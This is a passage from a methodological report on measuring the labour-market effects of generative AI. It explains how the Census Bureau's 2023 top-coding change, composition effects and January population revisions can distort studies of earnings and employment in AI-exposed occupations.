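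The graduate result could be due to chance. It is one of 25 estimates, covering five outcomes for five groups, and if the estimates were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would be that far from zero about one time in seven. However, Ahn and Carollo find something similar using a different approach, as graduates have become a larger share of the unemployed in groups with high exposure and adoption.

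Graduate employment in exposed occupations did not fall over the same period. It rose by an estimated 2.8 per cent for each 12 points of exposure, but the standard error is 1.75, so the true change could be zero. Dominski and colleagues suggest that graduates in these jobs are changing work more often, so more of them are between jobs at any moment. Slower hiring would have the same effect even if graduates changed jobs no more often than before.

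## Building an earnings series that can be compared over time

Comparing earnings over several years takes more decisions than comparing unemployment rates, because earnings are amounts rather than a yes-or-no status. A researcher has to choose an average, adjust for inflation, and decide how to treat missing answers and very high pay. In April 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, the Census Bureau changed how it records high pay, and that change alone can move an average by more than AI plausibly could.

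### Mean or median

The official median misses most gains at the top of the pay scale, and it moves slowly when it falls in a $50 band crowded with rounded answers. Suppose 40 per cent of an occupation's workers earn less than $975 and 30 per cent fall between $975 and $1,025, because many say they earn about $1,000. The median is a third of the way through the band, at about $992. If raises then move 3 per cent of workers into the band from below and another 3 per cent out of the top, the median rises by $5. With only 10 per cent of workers in the band and 48 per cent below it, the same raises would lift the median by $15.

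Two groups' medians can diverge because one is close to a round number. The Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026) warns that a median can grow at quite a different rate from a percentile just above or below it, so the neighbouring percentiles are worth checking too.

Median earnings for broad occupation groups show no simple pattern by exposure to generative AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median weekly pay rose 0.5 per cent for full-time managers and professionals and 3.4 per cent in sales and office jobs between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Both groups include many exposed occupations. Pay rose 4.4 per cent in production and transport jobs and 5.2 per cent in construction, maintenance and farming.

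### Weekly or hourly pay

Weekly pay also depends on hours, so some studies use hourly pay instead. According to IPUMS CPS, the weekly figure in the public records is the higher of what the person says they earn in a week and, for those on an hourly rate, that rate times their usual hours. For salaried workers, researchers divide weekly pay by usual hours, so an error in reported hours makes hourly pay wrong too. The limit on recorded pay also distorts hourly pay. Under the old limit of $2,884.61 a week, a salaried lawyer earning $5,000 for 40 hours appeared to earn $72 an hour, and one earning $5,000 for 60 hours appeared to earn $48.

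### Adjusting for prices

Most studies divide pay by the consumer price index for all urban consumers. The choice of a single index hardly affects studies that compare logarithms of pay, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone's figure in a given month. It does affect comparisons in dollars. If exposed workers earn $1,500 a week, others earn $800, and pay and prices both rise 10 per cent, the unadjusted gap grows from $700 to $770 although nobody's pay buys more.

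The base year also affects how large a result looks. Prices rose by about 46 per cent between January 2010 and late 2024, so a gain of $89 in January 2010 prices is about $130 in late-2024 prices.

Using one price index for everyone may also hide differences in inflation between groups. The Chicago Fed cites research suggesting that prices have risen faster in recent years for less well-off people. Workers less exposed to AI tend to earn less, so a common index may overstate their real pay growth relative to that of more exposed workers.

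### Missing answers and small samples

Many people don't tell the interviewer what they earn, so survey staff impute their earnings, which means estimating them from the answers of similar people. Those people may work in other occupations, which can make differences in pay growth between occupations look smaller than they are. If pay in an occupation rose 3 per cent because of AI, but 30 per cent of its earnings figures were imputed from people whose pay did not change, the measured rise would be 2.1 per cent.

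The records mark imputed answers, so researchers can remove them, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Methodology* cautions that the markers are not consistent over time. Removing imputed answers also assumes that people who won't report their pay had the same pay growth as people who will.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) exclude imputed wages in *Practice Makes Perfect*. Their main comparison uses 315,930 answers from 253 occupations between January 2018 and June 2026, or about 12 answers per occupation per month. An average of 12 people changes a great deal when one highly paid person joins or leaves the sample, so they pool months into years and estimate from individual workers instead of occupation averages.

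### How the records treat very high pay

The public records cap very high earnings to protect privacy, a practice economists call top-coding. From 1998 to March 2023 the cap was $2,884.61 a week, or $150,000 a year. It was never adjusted, according to the Census Bureau's *Changes to 2022 CPS Public Use Microdata Files* (2022), so inflation pushed more and more people over it. By 2022 about 7.5 per cent of workers were at the cap, according to the Chicago Fed, though the Census Bureau's *2023 Current Population Survey User Note* gives a share of 4 to 5 per cent.

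Under the new rule, the Bureau finds the top 3 per cent of earners each month and replaces each person's earnings in the public file with the group's average. In the Bureau's example, the top 3 per cent earn more than $2,400 and average $3,450, so the file shows $3,450 for each of them.

The new rule applied to households that joined the survey from January 2023 onwards. The first of them reported earnings in April 2023, at their fourth interview. People at their eighth interview kept the old limit through March 2024. For those 12 months, half of the earnings sample was under the old rule and half under the new one. Since April 2024, the new rule has applied to everyone.

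The Bureau also began rounding pay, to the nearest $2 for most workers and the nearest $20 above $2,000. IPUMS CPS applies this rounding to older records in its newer earnings variable but does not adjust their top-codes. Its older variable stops in March 2023, so a study that uses later IPUMS data has to use the newer variable and account for the change in top-codes.

### What the change does to an average

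The new recorded value averaged $9,334.70 between April 2023 and June 2026, according to the Chicago Fed, and exceeded $12,000 in some months. The effect on the mean is:

rise in recorded mean = share top-coded × (new value − old value)

0.03 × ($9,334.70 − $2,884.61) = $193.50

Average recorded pay rises by more than $190 a week even if nobody gets a raise. Recording the actual pay of people between the old limit and the new cut-off raises the average a little more.

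The phase-in spreads this jump over two steps, in April 2023 and April 2024, so in annual data it can look like two years of strong pay growth. The Chicago Fed calculated real pay growth within each quarter of the pay scale. In the top quarter, growth in mean pay peaked at about 17 per cent a year in late 2024, while growth in median pay held steady from mid-2023 to mid-2025.

The old limit had the opposite effect because it stayed fixed while prices rose. In January 2010 prices, it was worth $2,885 at the start of 2010 and about $2,100 by the end of 2022. A surgeon who earned more than the limit throughout those years would appear to have lost more than a quarter of their real pay, whatever they actually earned. Means from the raw records therefore understate growth at the top before April 2023 and overstate it afterwards.

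The change in top-coding matters for studies of AI because top earners are concentrated in exposed jobs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found top-coded pay in 11.5 per cent of observations in the most exposed quarter of occupations, ranked by Felten's score, and 0.7 per cent in the least exposed quarter. If two thirds of the top 3 per cent of earners work in the most exposed quarter, they make up about 8 per cent of its workers, and the $6,450 jump raises its recorded mean by about $520 a week. Multiplying the jump by the gap between the two top-coded shares gives about $700, which is too high because many people who were over the old limit are below the new cut-off. In an occupation with 12 answers a month, the jump for a single top earner raises the mean by about $540.

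### Repairing the series

Medians avoid most of the top-coding problem unless more than half of a group is top-coded. For means, the simplest solution is to apply the same limit to every month. The Census Bureau advises researchers who combine months to use the lowest top-code among them, which is $2,884.61 for any comparison across the change in top-coding. Inflation erodes the value of a fixed dollar limit, so it is better to adjust the limit for inflation. A limit of $2,884.61 in August 2025 corresponds to roughly $2,650 in November 2022. A study that uses a common limit can't detect earnings gains above it.

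The Atlanta Fed drops top-coded workers from its Wage Growth Tracker, which follows the pay of people who stay employed. In a comparison of average earnings over time, dropping them removes about 7.5 per cent of workers before the change in top-coding and 3 per cent after it, so the average rises because more high earners stay in the sample.

Another method is to estimate what top earners were paid. EPI assumes that high pay follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people earning more than a given amount falls by a constant percentage for each 1 per cent increase in that amount. If that percentage is α, then:

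mean pay above the limit = limit × α ÷ (α − 1)

If α is 2, mean weekly earnings above the $2,884.61 limit are $5,769, and if α is 3, they are $4,327. When 7.5 per cent of workers are over the limit, that difference changes the overall mean by about $108 a week. EPI estimates α from the upper fifth of the pay scale, separately for men and women. From April 2024 it uses the Census Bureau's own values instead, so an error in α creates a false jump in the series at that point.

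### The $89 gain in exposed occupations

Chen and colleagues studied weekly earnings as well as unemployment. Using plain difference-in-differences, they estimate that pay in exposed occupations rose by $95.65 a week compared with other occupations, in January 2010 prices. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison occupations to match past trends, gives an average gain of $89. Most exposed occupations gained, but some lost. They conclude that AI made workers more productive and that employers responded by raising pay.

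An increase of $89 is about $130 in late-2024 dollars, or about 11 per cent of the median full-time wage then. Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them would justify an average increase of about 2 per cent.

The paper dates the top-code change to April 2024, when the new rule reached everyone, but describes no correction for it. Its earnings figures rise most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Between December 2022 and August 2025, real pay rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and $60 in the less exposed half. In the same prices, the official real median earnings of full-time workers rose by only about $30 between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

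The change in top-coding could account for much or all of the $89, according to a rough calculation made for this report, not taken from Chen's paper. In January 2010 prices, the recorded value jumps by about $4,420. The study covers 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The new rule applied to none of the earnings sample for four of those months, half of it for 12 and all of it for 17, so on average about 70 per cent of the jump applies. The table assumes that each half of the occupations has the same number of workers.

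| Share of the top 3% who work in the exposed half | Top-coded, exposed half (%) | Top-coded, other half (%) | False gain once the rule covers everyone ($) | False gain averaged over the 33 months ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88 | 62 |
| Three quarters | 4.5 | 1.5 | 133 | 92 |
| Five sixths | 5.0 | 1.0 | 177 | 123 |

If about three quarters of the top earners work in the exposed half, the new rule alone produces the whole $89 estimate. The share could be lower, because Chen's exposure score depends on what people ask Claude to do and may class some well-paid managers and doctors as less exposed. The synthetic comparison group may also include well-paid occupations, whose recorded pay jumped too. Rerunning the study with the same limit on recorded pay in every month would show how much of the estimate comes from the rule. Without that, the $89 is weak evidence that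 AI raised anyone's pay.

### Returns to schooling and experience

Levy Yeyati and colleagues ask whether AI changed how much employers pay for schooling and experience within an occupation. Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent higher hourly pay in the most exposed quarter of occupations and 1.7 per cent in the least exposed. Afterwards, the figure fell to 6.9 per cent in the most exposed quarter and stayed at 1.7 per cent in the least exposed. They estimate the relative fall at 0.55 log points (standard error 0.19), a unit close to a percentage point for small changes. The pay gap between two workers in the same exposed occupation whose schooling differs by four years would shrink from about 35 to 32 per cent.

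Experience, measured as years since leaving school, became more valuable early in a career and less valuable later. The value of an extra year rose by 0.26 log points for someone with three years' experience and fell by 0.12 log points for someone with 25. The suggested explanation is that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, which lowers the premium for schooling and raises the value of judgement learned through practice, while some older workers' know-how goes out of date.

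They treat top-coded pay as censored, which means they use only the fact that it exceeds some amount. For most workers the model calculates how likely the recorded wage is, given the person's schooling, experience and occupation. For a top-coded worker it calculates the probability of earning more than the limit:

1 − Φ((ln c − m) ÷ σ)

Here c is the limit, m is the model's predicted log pay for such a worker, σ is the typical spread around that prediction, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. Under the new rule, c is the highest wage that month that is not top-coded. The computer then searches for the coefficients that make the full set of records most likely. The method assumes that log pay is normally distributed around the prediction. This is doubtful for the very highest earners, but only 5.9 per cent of the sample is top-coded.

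Using the Census Bureau's new values for top-coded earnings without adjustment shrinks the fall in the return to schooling from 0.55 to 0.09 log points, and 0.09 is indistinguishable from zero. Top-coded workers tend to have more schooling, so the higher recorded values make schooling seem more rewarding just after ChatGPT's release. With the same limit of $2,884.61 in every month, the fall is 0.53 points. It is 0.40 with a limit of $2,500 and 0.45 with a limit of $2,000. A working paper by Absawy, which Levy Yeyati's team cites, used the same survey and found a rising education premium.

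The schooling result depends on how AI exposure is measured, a weakness unrelated to top-coding. Felten's score combines ten AI applications. The estimated fall is 0.70 points using exposure to image generation alone, but 0.14 points (standard error 0.16) using exposure to language modelling, the technology behind ChatGPT. The gain for early-career workers is clearest with the language score and nearly disappears with Eloundou's score.

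### Why studies of pay disagree

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Dallas Fed, February 2026), Scott Davis found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022 across 205 occupations. But the relationship varied with an occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. Where the premium is zero, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with annual wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations with premiums near the top of the range, such as law, it is associated with growth about 0.2 points higher.

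Davis also reports that average weekly wages rose 8.5 per cent in the most exposed tenth of industries and 7.5 per cent nationally. The rise was 16.7 per cent in computer systems design, where employment fell 5 per cent. If most of the lost jobs were junior, average pay would rise even if nobody who stayed got a raise.

An employer survey points to lower pay in occupations more exposed to generative AI. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers what they pay in each occupation. They compared occupations within industries such as finance, information and professional services. Median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 10th, was 6.7 per cent lower in 2024 and 4.9 per cent lower in 2025 than the 2022 pattern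 would predict. They found no detectable change in employment.

Before 2022 the occupations' pay had followed similar paths, and adjusting for remote work did not remove the gap, but its size depends on how the study weights occupations. The study's main method, which adjusts the weights to make more and less exposed occupations comparable, gives an average decline of 4.6 per cent over the whole period after ChatGPT's release. The decline is about 1.3 per cent without that adjustment and about 6.8 per cent with another version of it. Each release of the survey also pools three years of employers' answers, so the survey is better at showing slow changes than at dating them.

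Azar's team also examined job adverts and online career profiles. By 2026, advertised pay in highly exposed jobs was 8.7 per cent lower and starting pay was 10.8 per cent lower, though the starting pay figure is partly modelled. Direct moves between employers fell by more than a quarter. If workers in exposed jobs get fewer outside offers, employers have less reason to raise their pay.

| Study | Pay measure | Comparison | Result for exposed jobs |
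|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mean weekly pay, top-codes as recorded | More and less exposed halves of all occupations, since 2010 | $89 a week higher, in 2010 prices |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Hourly pay, top-codes as censored | Most and least exposed quarters, since 2018 | About 3% lower for a graduate with 15 years' experience |
| Davis | Wage growth by occupation | 205 occupations, since late 2022 | No difference on average |
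| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly pay, from employers | Occupations within the same office-based industry, since 2018 | 4.9% lower in 2025 |

Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of average, since gains for a few very well-paid people raise the mean but not the median. A jump in top earners' recorded pay has the same effect even if their actual pay hasn't changed, and the only clearly positive result in the table comes from the study that describes no correction for such a jump. The two negative results come from different surveys, and neither study treats top-codes as actual pay.

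All four results describe pay in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, so they can't show whether AI held down pay in exposed jobs or lower-paid workers caught up for other reasons. Azar's comparison within industries reduces that problem because it doesn't compare accountants with roofers, but receptionists and lawyers in the same industry can still have different pay trends. A relative decline of a few per cent is better supported than a gain of 11 per cent, but the evidence that AI caused the decline is much weaker than the evidence that it happened.

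## Allowing for changes in who is working

Median weekly earnings in the United States rose 6 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2020, from $951 to $1,008. Over the same period, the number of full-time employees fell from 116.9 million to 104.3 million as the pandemic took hold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explained at the time that lower-paid workers had lost more jobs than higher-paid ones. People who lose their jobs drop out of the earnings data, so the median shifted to a higher-paid worker.

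The San Francisco Fed (2020) compared the official median of weekly earnings with the median for people who had worked full-time all year. Over the year to the second quarter of 2020, the official median rose 10.4 per cent, almost eight percentage points more than the median for the steadily employed, whose pay growth had slowed since the end of 2019.

The distortion reversed when lower-paid people returned to work. Median weekly earnings didn't pass $1,008 again until the first quarter of 2022, by which time 14 million more people were working full-time. A study of AI and pay that starts in 2020 or 2021 will pick up some of this reversal.

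### Splitting a change in an average

Average weekly earnings can change because different people are working, which economists call a composition effect. For example, AI might let an employer do without some of its junior staff.

| | Lower-paid staff | Higher-paid staff | Average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 on $600 | 50 on $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Ten lower-paid staff leave | 40 on $600 | 50 on $1,800 | $1,267 |
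| Ten leave and the rest take a 2% pay cut | 40 on $588 | 50 on $1,764 | $1,241 |

In the second row the average rises by $67 although nobody got a raise. In the third it rises by $41 although everyone who stayed took a cut. A formula can separate the two influences:

change in average = Σ (group's share × change in group's pay) + Σ (change in group's share × group's pay)

Both sums cover all the groups. The first uses the midpoint of each group's starting and ending shares, and the second uses the midpoint of its starting and ending pay, so that the two parts add up exactly to the total change. In the third row, the first sum is −$25 because of the pay cut, and the second is +$66 because the lower-paid group's share of staff fell from 50 to 44 per cent.

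The formula works only for means, but medians have the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that median earnings could rise among both younger and older workers and still fall overall if the lower-paid younger group became a much larger share of all workers.

Losing low-paid workers can raise an industry's average pay by only a limited amount. If 5 per cent of its workers leave and they earned half the average, average pay rises by about 2.6 per cent. Even if they had earned almost nothing, it would rise by only 5.3 per cent. In computer systems design, where the Dallas Fed reported a 5 per cent fall in employment, average pay grew about nine percentage points more than it did nationally. The loss of junior jobs alone can't explain that gap, although replacing juniors with senior staff could widen it.

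### Age, education and immigration in the unemployment rate

The same formula applies to unemployment, with each group's share of the labour force in place of its share of staff and its unemployment rate in place of its pay. Older and more educated people have lower unemployment rates, so the national rate tends to fall as their share of the labour force grows.

Fang and Mohnen (2025), in *Demographic Changes and the Unemployment Rate*, divided the labour force into 120 groups by age, education, race and sex. They first held each group's unemployment rate at its 2025 average and let the groups' shares of the labour force change as they actually did. Then they fixed the shares and let the rates change. In both calculations, demographic change lowered unemployment by about 0.4 percentage points over 30 years. Without it, the rate in August 2025 would have been 4.7 per cent instead of 4.3. Most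 of the effect came between 2000 and 2010.

Changes in who is working have a larger effect on unemployment over a longer period. In *What's Behind the Declining Trend Unemployment Rate?*, Hornstein, Kudlyak and colleagues (2026) estimate that the underlying unemployment rate, which excludes the ups and downs of the economy, fell from 7.8 per cent in 1976 to 4.8 per cent in 2024. Rising education accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the fall and ageing for about 0.7. They expect demographic change to lower the rate by another 0.4 points over the next 20 years. At that pace, it would have lowered the national rate by less than 0.1 points since ChatGPT's release, too little to hide a large effect of AI.

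Economists call this kind of calculation a shift-share analysis, and they have used it for at least five decades, according to *The Impact of the Age Distribution on Unemployment*, a Boston Fed paper. The calculation treats each group's unemployment rate as independent of the group's size, which may be wrong. If more graduates compete for the same office jobs, their unemployment rate may rise, and the calculation would count that as a change within the group rather than an effect of its size.

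More recently, immigration may also have changed who is working. The share of noncitizens among people aged 16 and over rose from 7.7 per cent in late 2021 to 9.2 per cent at the end of 2024, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Immigration and the Unemployment Rate in 2023–2024* (2026). Since 1994, the job-finding rate has averaged 44.2 per cent for unemployed noncitizens and 34.8 per cent for unemployed citizens, so a larger share of noncitizens should lower unemployment slightly.

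The Cleveland Fed's economists also calculated what unemployment would have been if the noncitizen share had stayed at its late 2022 level and noncitizens' chances of gaining or losing work had changed only as much as citizens' did. The rate would have been at most 0.08 percentage points lower, while it actually rose by 0.6 points. Immigration therefore explains little of the rise in unemployment that some people attribute to AI.

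### Fixed weights and controls

One remedy is to keep the groups' shares fixed. In the pay-cut example, giving each group its original weight of one half produces an average of $1,176, which correctly shows a 2 per cent fall.

Fixed weights require enough people in every group. If about 46,000 people contribute to the national unemployment rate in a month, 120 groups would average about 380 people each. Among the most exposed quarter of workers, each group would average fewer than 100 people, about 24 of whom would be due to report earnings. Researchers can use broader groups, but then they miss changes in who is working within each one.

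Another remedy is to use individual records and control for each person's characteristics in a regression:

log pay = occupation + month + β × exposure + γ × (age, education, sex and so on) + remaining variation

The occupation and month terms work as they do in the unemployment regressions. The coefficients γ estimate how much pay differs with age, education and other characteristics, so β describes how pay changes with exposure among people with the same recorded characteristics. This estimate can still be wrong if the people who leave work differ in ways the survey doesn't record. If an employer lays off the weakest performers among its 28-year-old graduates, the group's average pay rises, but its recorded age and education do not change.

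Both remedies also narrow the question. If AI keeps young people out of an occupation, the resulting change in the workforce is itself an effect of AI. An adjusted figure can show whether pay changed for a given kind of worker, but it leaves out the people who lost their chance of a job, so it helps to report the unadjusted figure too.

### Following the same person

The surest way to keep the group constant is to follow the same people over time. Solon, Barsky and Parker (1994) did this in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages*, using a long-running survey. They found that individuals' real wages rose substantially in booms and fell back in recessions, although average real wages in national statistics seemed to change little. The pattern did not show in the national average because low-skilled workers had more weight in it during booms.

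In the recession of the mid-1970s, for example, unemployment rose from 5.6 per cent in 1974 to 8.5 per cent in 1975. Real wage growth for the people in the survey fell from about 2.0 per cent to −0.7 per cent, while growth in the national average rose from about −0.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

The two earnings answers that each person gives the CPS, 12 months apart, allow a similar comparison. The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* uses these answers as follows:

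1. Convert weekly pay to hourly pay for people who don't report an hourly rate.
2. Remove top-coded and imputed pay, farm workers, and anyone recorded as earning less than $2.13 an hour. This leaves about 9,300 people a month.
3. Find those who also reported pay a year earlier, about 2,000 people.
4. Calculate each person's percentage change in pay and take the median.
5. Average the result with those of the previous two months.

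This gives the median of individual workers' pay changes, which differs from the change in median pay because the person in the middle of the pay scale this year is almost certainly not the person who was there last year.

The method leaves out anyone who wasn't employed at both interviews, so it can't show what AI does to the pay of people starting their first job. The remaining sample is older and more educated than the workforce. The survey also doesn't follow people who move, so it misses the pay of someone who moved to another city for a better job. The Atlanta Fed (2024) says the figures lag behind changes in the labour market, partly because they compare pay over a year. It publishes versions weighted to match the current workforce or that of 1997, but weighting can't add people who have no earlier pay to compare.

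The sample is also small for studying the effects of AI. If a quarter of the 2,000 people work in the most exposed occupations and a fifth of those are under 30, the sample has only about 100 young exposed workers each month. The Atlanta Fed publishes figures for smaller groups only as 12-month averages.

A gap between matched pay growth and growth in the average doesn't have to come from people joining or leaving. Suppose a worker on $600 gets a 10 per cent raise and one on $1,800 gets 2 per cent. The average of the two raises is 6 per cent, but average pay rises from $1,200 to $1,248, or 4 per cent. Growth in average pay gives each person's raise a weight equal to their share of total earnings:

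0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Cline, Rich and Tracy (2026), in *How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?*, argue that this weighting explains most of what Solon's team attributed to composition. They used 1984 to 2022 data from a US survey that follows people when they move. When unemployment was one point lower relative to its long-run level, individual pay growth was 0.60 points higher and growth in average pay was 0.36 points higher. The weighting of raises accounted for 95 per cent of the gap between these two figures, and changes in who was working and in their hours accounted for the rest.

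The studies cover different periods, and unemployment was more volatile in the earlier period. Solon's team also separated workers only by sex and treated whatever was left over as composition. In Cline's results the composition effect still raises average pay in severe recessions, as it did in 2020. In ordinary years, though, it would be a mistake to treat the whole gap between the Atlanta Fed's figure and average earnings as a sign that AI is removing lower-paid workers.

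### Earnings in exposed occupations

Dominski and colleagues found that average pay rose in exposed occupations and that the mix of workers changed. For each standard-deviation increase in exposure (about 12 points on their scale), the share of full-time workers who were under 30 fell by 1.59 percentage points over three years, and the share with a bachelor's degree rose by 1.76 points. In the placebo period before ChatGPT, the share of young workers was stable and the share of graduates rose by 0.53 points, so part of the later rise in graduates may continue an older trend.

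The table shows their estimates for real hourly earnings, in log points. Each estimate is for one standard deviation of the exposure measure used in that comparison.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 with first half of 2026, quarter by quarter | 1.94 | 0.80 |
| Same period, six-month averages | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Same occupation over time, every quarter from 2023 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
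| Individual workers over time, adjusted for their characteristics | −0.09 | 0.64 |
| Placebo period before ChatGPT | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The first comparison adjusts for each occupation's workforce in 2023 but not for later changes. Dominski's team conclude that average pay rose because of who works in these occupations, not because the same kind of worker earned more. The size of the shift makes this plausible. In the third quarter of 2026, graduates aged 25 and over earned about 57 log points more than people who had only finished high school, and workers aged 25 and over earned about 53 log points more than younger ones. Multiplying these gaps by the changes in these groups' shares gives about 1.8 log points, nearly all of the 1.94. This probably overstates the effect, because pay gaps are smaller within an occupation and the two shifts overlap.

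However, the table doesn't prove the explanation. The estimate for the same occupation over time is about zero even without adjusting for workers' characteristics, and the adjustment barely changes it, so the positive result disappears because of the change in method. Pay in the three-year comparison also rose within some groups, by 3.12 log points for people aged 30 to 49 and 2.60 for graduates, which a shift between age or education groups can't explain. Those groups include many high earners, whose recorded pay jumped when the Census Bureau changed its top-coding rule in 2023. A more direct test would repeat the three-year comparison while holding each occupation's mix of ages and education at its 2023 level and applying the same limit on recorded pay throughout.

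Weekly pay can also rise because fewer people work part-time. In exposed occupations, the share of part-time workers fell by 0.74 percentage points per standard deviation, and average hours rose by 0.20 a week. For someone working 40 hours, that adds 0.5 per cent to weekly pay at the same hourly rate. Dominski's team attribute most of the increase in hours to the smaller share of part-time workers, so it doesn't mean that individuals worked longer.

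The change in age has much less effect on unemployment. If the unemployment rate were four points higher for workers under 30 than for older workers, a fall of 1.6 points in the younger group's share would lower the occupation's rate by only about 0.06 points.

### The January break in the number of workers

The measured number of workers can also change even when nobody has moved or changed jobs, because statisticians reweight the survey to new population estimates each January and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't revise the official figures for earlier months.

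The table shows the last two revisions, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2025* (2025) and *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026). For each, statisticians recalculated the December figures with the new population estimates.

| Effect of the revision | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
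| Population aged 16 and over | +2,871,000 | −231,000 |
| Employed people | +2,000,000 | −1,432,000 |
| Unemployed people | +105,000 | +15,000 |
| People outside the labour force | +765,000 | +1,185,000 |
| Unemployment rate (points) | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Employed share of the population (points) | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The 2025 revision mostly reflected higher immigration. The 2026 revision barely changed the total population, but it included fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over. The estimated share of people aged 65 and over rose by 0.62 percentage points in one month, more than it usually rises in a year, according to St. Louis Fed figures in Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026).

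Anyone who compared employment in December 2025 and January 2026 without allowing for the revision could conclude that 1.4 million jobs had been lost. That is about 40 per cent of the jobs that would be lost if employers turned all the time AI saves into job cuts, and more than the fall in the labour force over the year to November 2026.

The unemployment rate is steadier because it divides one count by another. If every person's weight rises by 2 per cent, the number of unemployed people and the labour force both rise by 2 per cent, and the rate stays the same. In the 2026 revision the weights didn't all change equally, but the unrounded rate rose only from 4.10 to 4.15 per cent. Rates for smaller groups moved more, and the rate for Hispanic workers rose by 0.2 percentage points.

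The revision can also distort comparisons between occupations. It raised the number of employed Asian people by 7.1 per cent and cut the number of employed white people by 3.8 per cent, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it counts race. If all the workers in two occupations are Asian or white, measured employment would fall by about 0.2 per cent in the one where a third are Asian and by about 3.2 per cent in the one where 5 per cent are. The first occupation would appear to gain about 3 per cent relative to the second, even if no employer hired or dismissed anyone. The usual adjustment for changes that affect every occupation equally would not remove this gap.

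The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a smoother version of the national counts back to April 2020, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. It multiplies each month's official figure by two factors:

adjusted count = official count × population factor × composition factor

The population factor is each month's new population estimate divided by the old one. The composition factor allows for the change in the mix of people. For employment, it is about 0.992 and is the same in every month. The method therefore assumes that the whole change in the mix applied equally from 2020 onwards, although some of it probably developed gradually.

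The Bureau does not publish adjusted counts for particular groups of people, so the method doesn't solve the problem for studies of young or exposed workers. Researchers can avoid the break by comparing months within one calendar year, such as January and November 2026, but that leaves only ten months for an effect to appear. For longer periods, an occupation's unemployment rate is a safer measure than its number of workers, although it leaves out people who never got a job in that occupation.

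## Checking hiring and young workers

An employer can stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. Because household surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, the people it would have hired don't count toward the occupation's unemployment rate. To detect this kind of change, researchers count the young people working in each occupation and follow individuals from one interview to the next to see who gets hired.

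### Counting young workers

Dominski and colleagues compared the number of workers in each occupation in the first half of 2026 with the number three years earlier. For each group, the table shows how much more the number of workers changed with each extra standard deviation of exposure (about 12 points on their scale), with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Number of workers (log points) | Unemployment rate (percentage points) |
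|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −8.20 (1.92) | −0.04 (0.30) |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.80 (2.58) | −0.54 (0.40) |
| Under 30, bachelor's degree | −2.87 (3.46) | about 0.5 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 0.66 (1.60) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Aged 50 to 64 | −0.83 (1.88) | 0.21 (0.20) |

The number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8 per cent, but their unemployment rate did not rise. The placebo test for the years before ChatGPT gives −0.70 log points with a standard error of 2.06, so these occupations were not already losing young workers nearly as fast.

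A fall of this size among young workers can go undetected in total employment. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in these occupations, so an 8-point fall among them lowers total employment by about 2 points. The estimate for workers of all ages is close to that, at −1.89 points, and is too small to distinguish from chance.

Office and administrative occupations employ 13 per cent of young workers but account for 42 per cent of young people's estimated job losses. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the total. Computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose most, account for 2 per cent.

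About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose relatively little, such as nursing, because the number of young workers there held steady or grew. If hospitals were hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, that part of the estimate isn't an effect of AI. But healthcare can't explain the whole result, because the estimate stayed between −6.2 and −9.0 points when Dominski's team dropped each of the 22 broad occupational groups in turn.

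The estimate depends heavily on the end date. It is −3.2 points for the three years to the last quarter of 2025 and −8.2 points for the three years to the first quarter of 2026. AI agents were coming into wide use then, but Dominski's team say that two quarters of data are too few to separate the agents' effect from other changes in early 2026. One of those changes was the January 2026 revision of the survey's population estimates. The study adjusts for the age, race and region of each occupation's workforce, which should remove much of any distortion, but perhaps not all. A separate calculation that follows each occupation through every quarter since early 2023 gives a fall of about 5 points, which is probably the safer figure for now.

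### Following people from one month to the next

Employment in an occupation can fall because employers hired fewer people or because they lost more of them. To tell which, researchers link each person's CPS answers in consecutive months. Someone who was studying in March and working as a receptionist in April is an entrant to that occupation, while a March receptionist who was unemployed in April is a leaver.

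If the share of workers who leave each month is steady, employment settles at:

workers = monthly hires ÷ monthly exit rate

A cut in hiring reduces the number of workers only slowly. Suppose 6 per cent of an occupation's young workers leave each month, whether for another job, for university or because they turn 30, and employers hire 60 replacements. Employment settles at 60/0.06, or 1,000. If employers then cut hiring to 54 a month, employment gradually falls to 900 without layoffs, with about half of the fall in the first 11 months.

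In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco split CPS respondents into three equal groups by AI exposure and compared people aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. They averaged each series over 12 months to reduce noise. Young workers in the most exposed third of occupations did not become more likely to move from work into unemployment, and young unemployed people from those occupations found jobs about as often as other groups.

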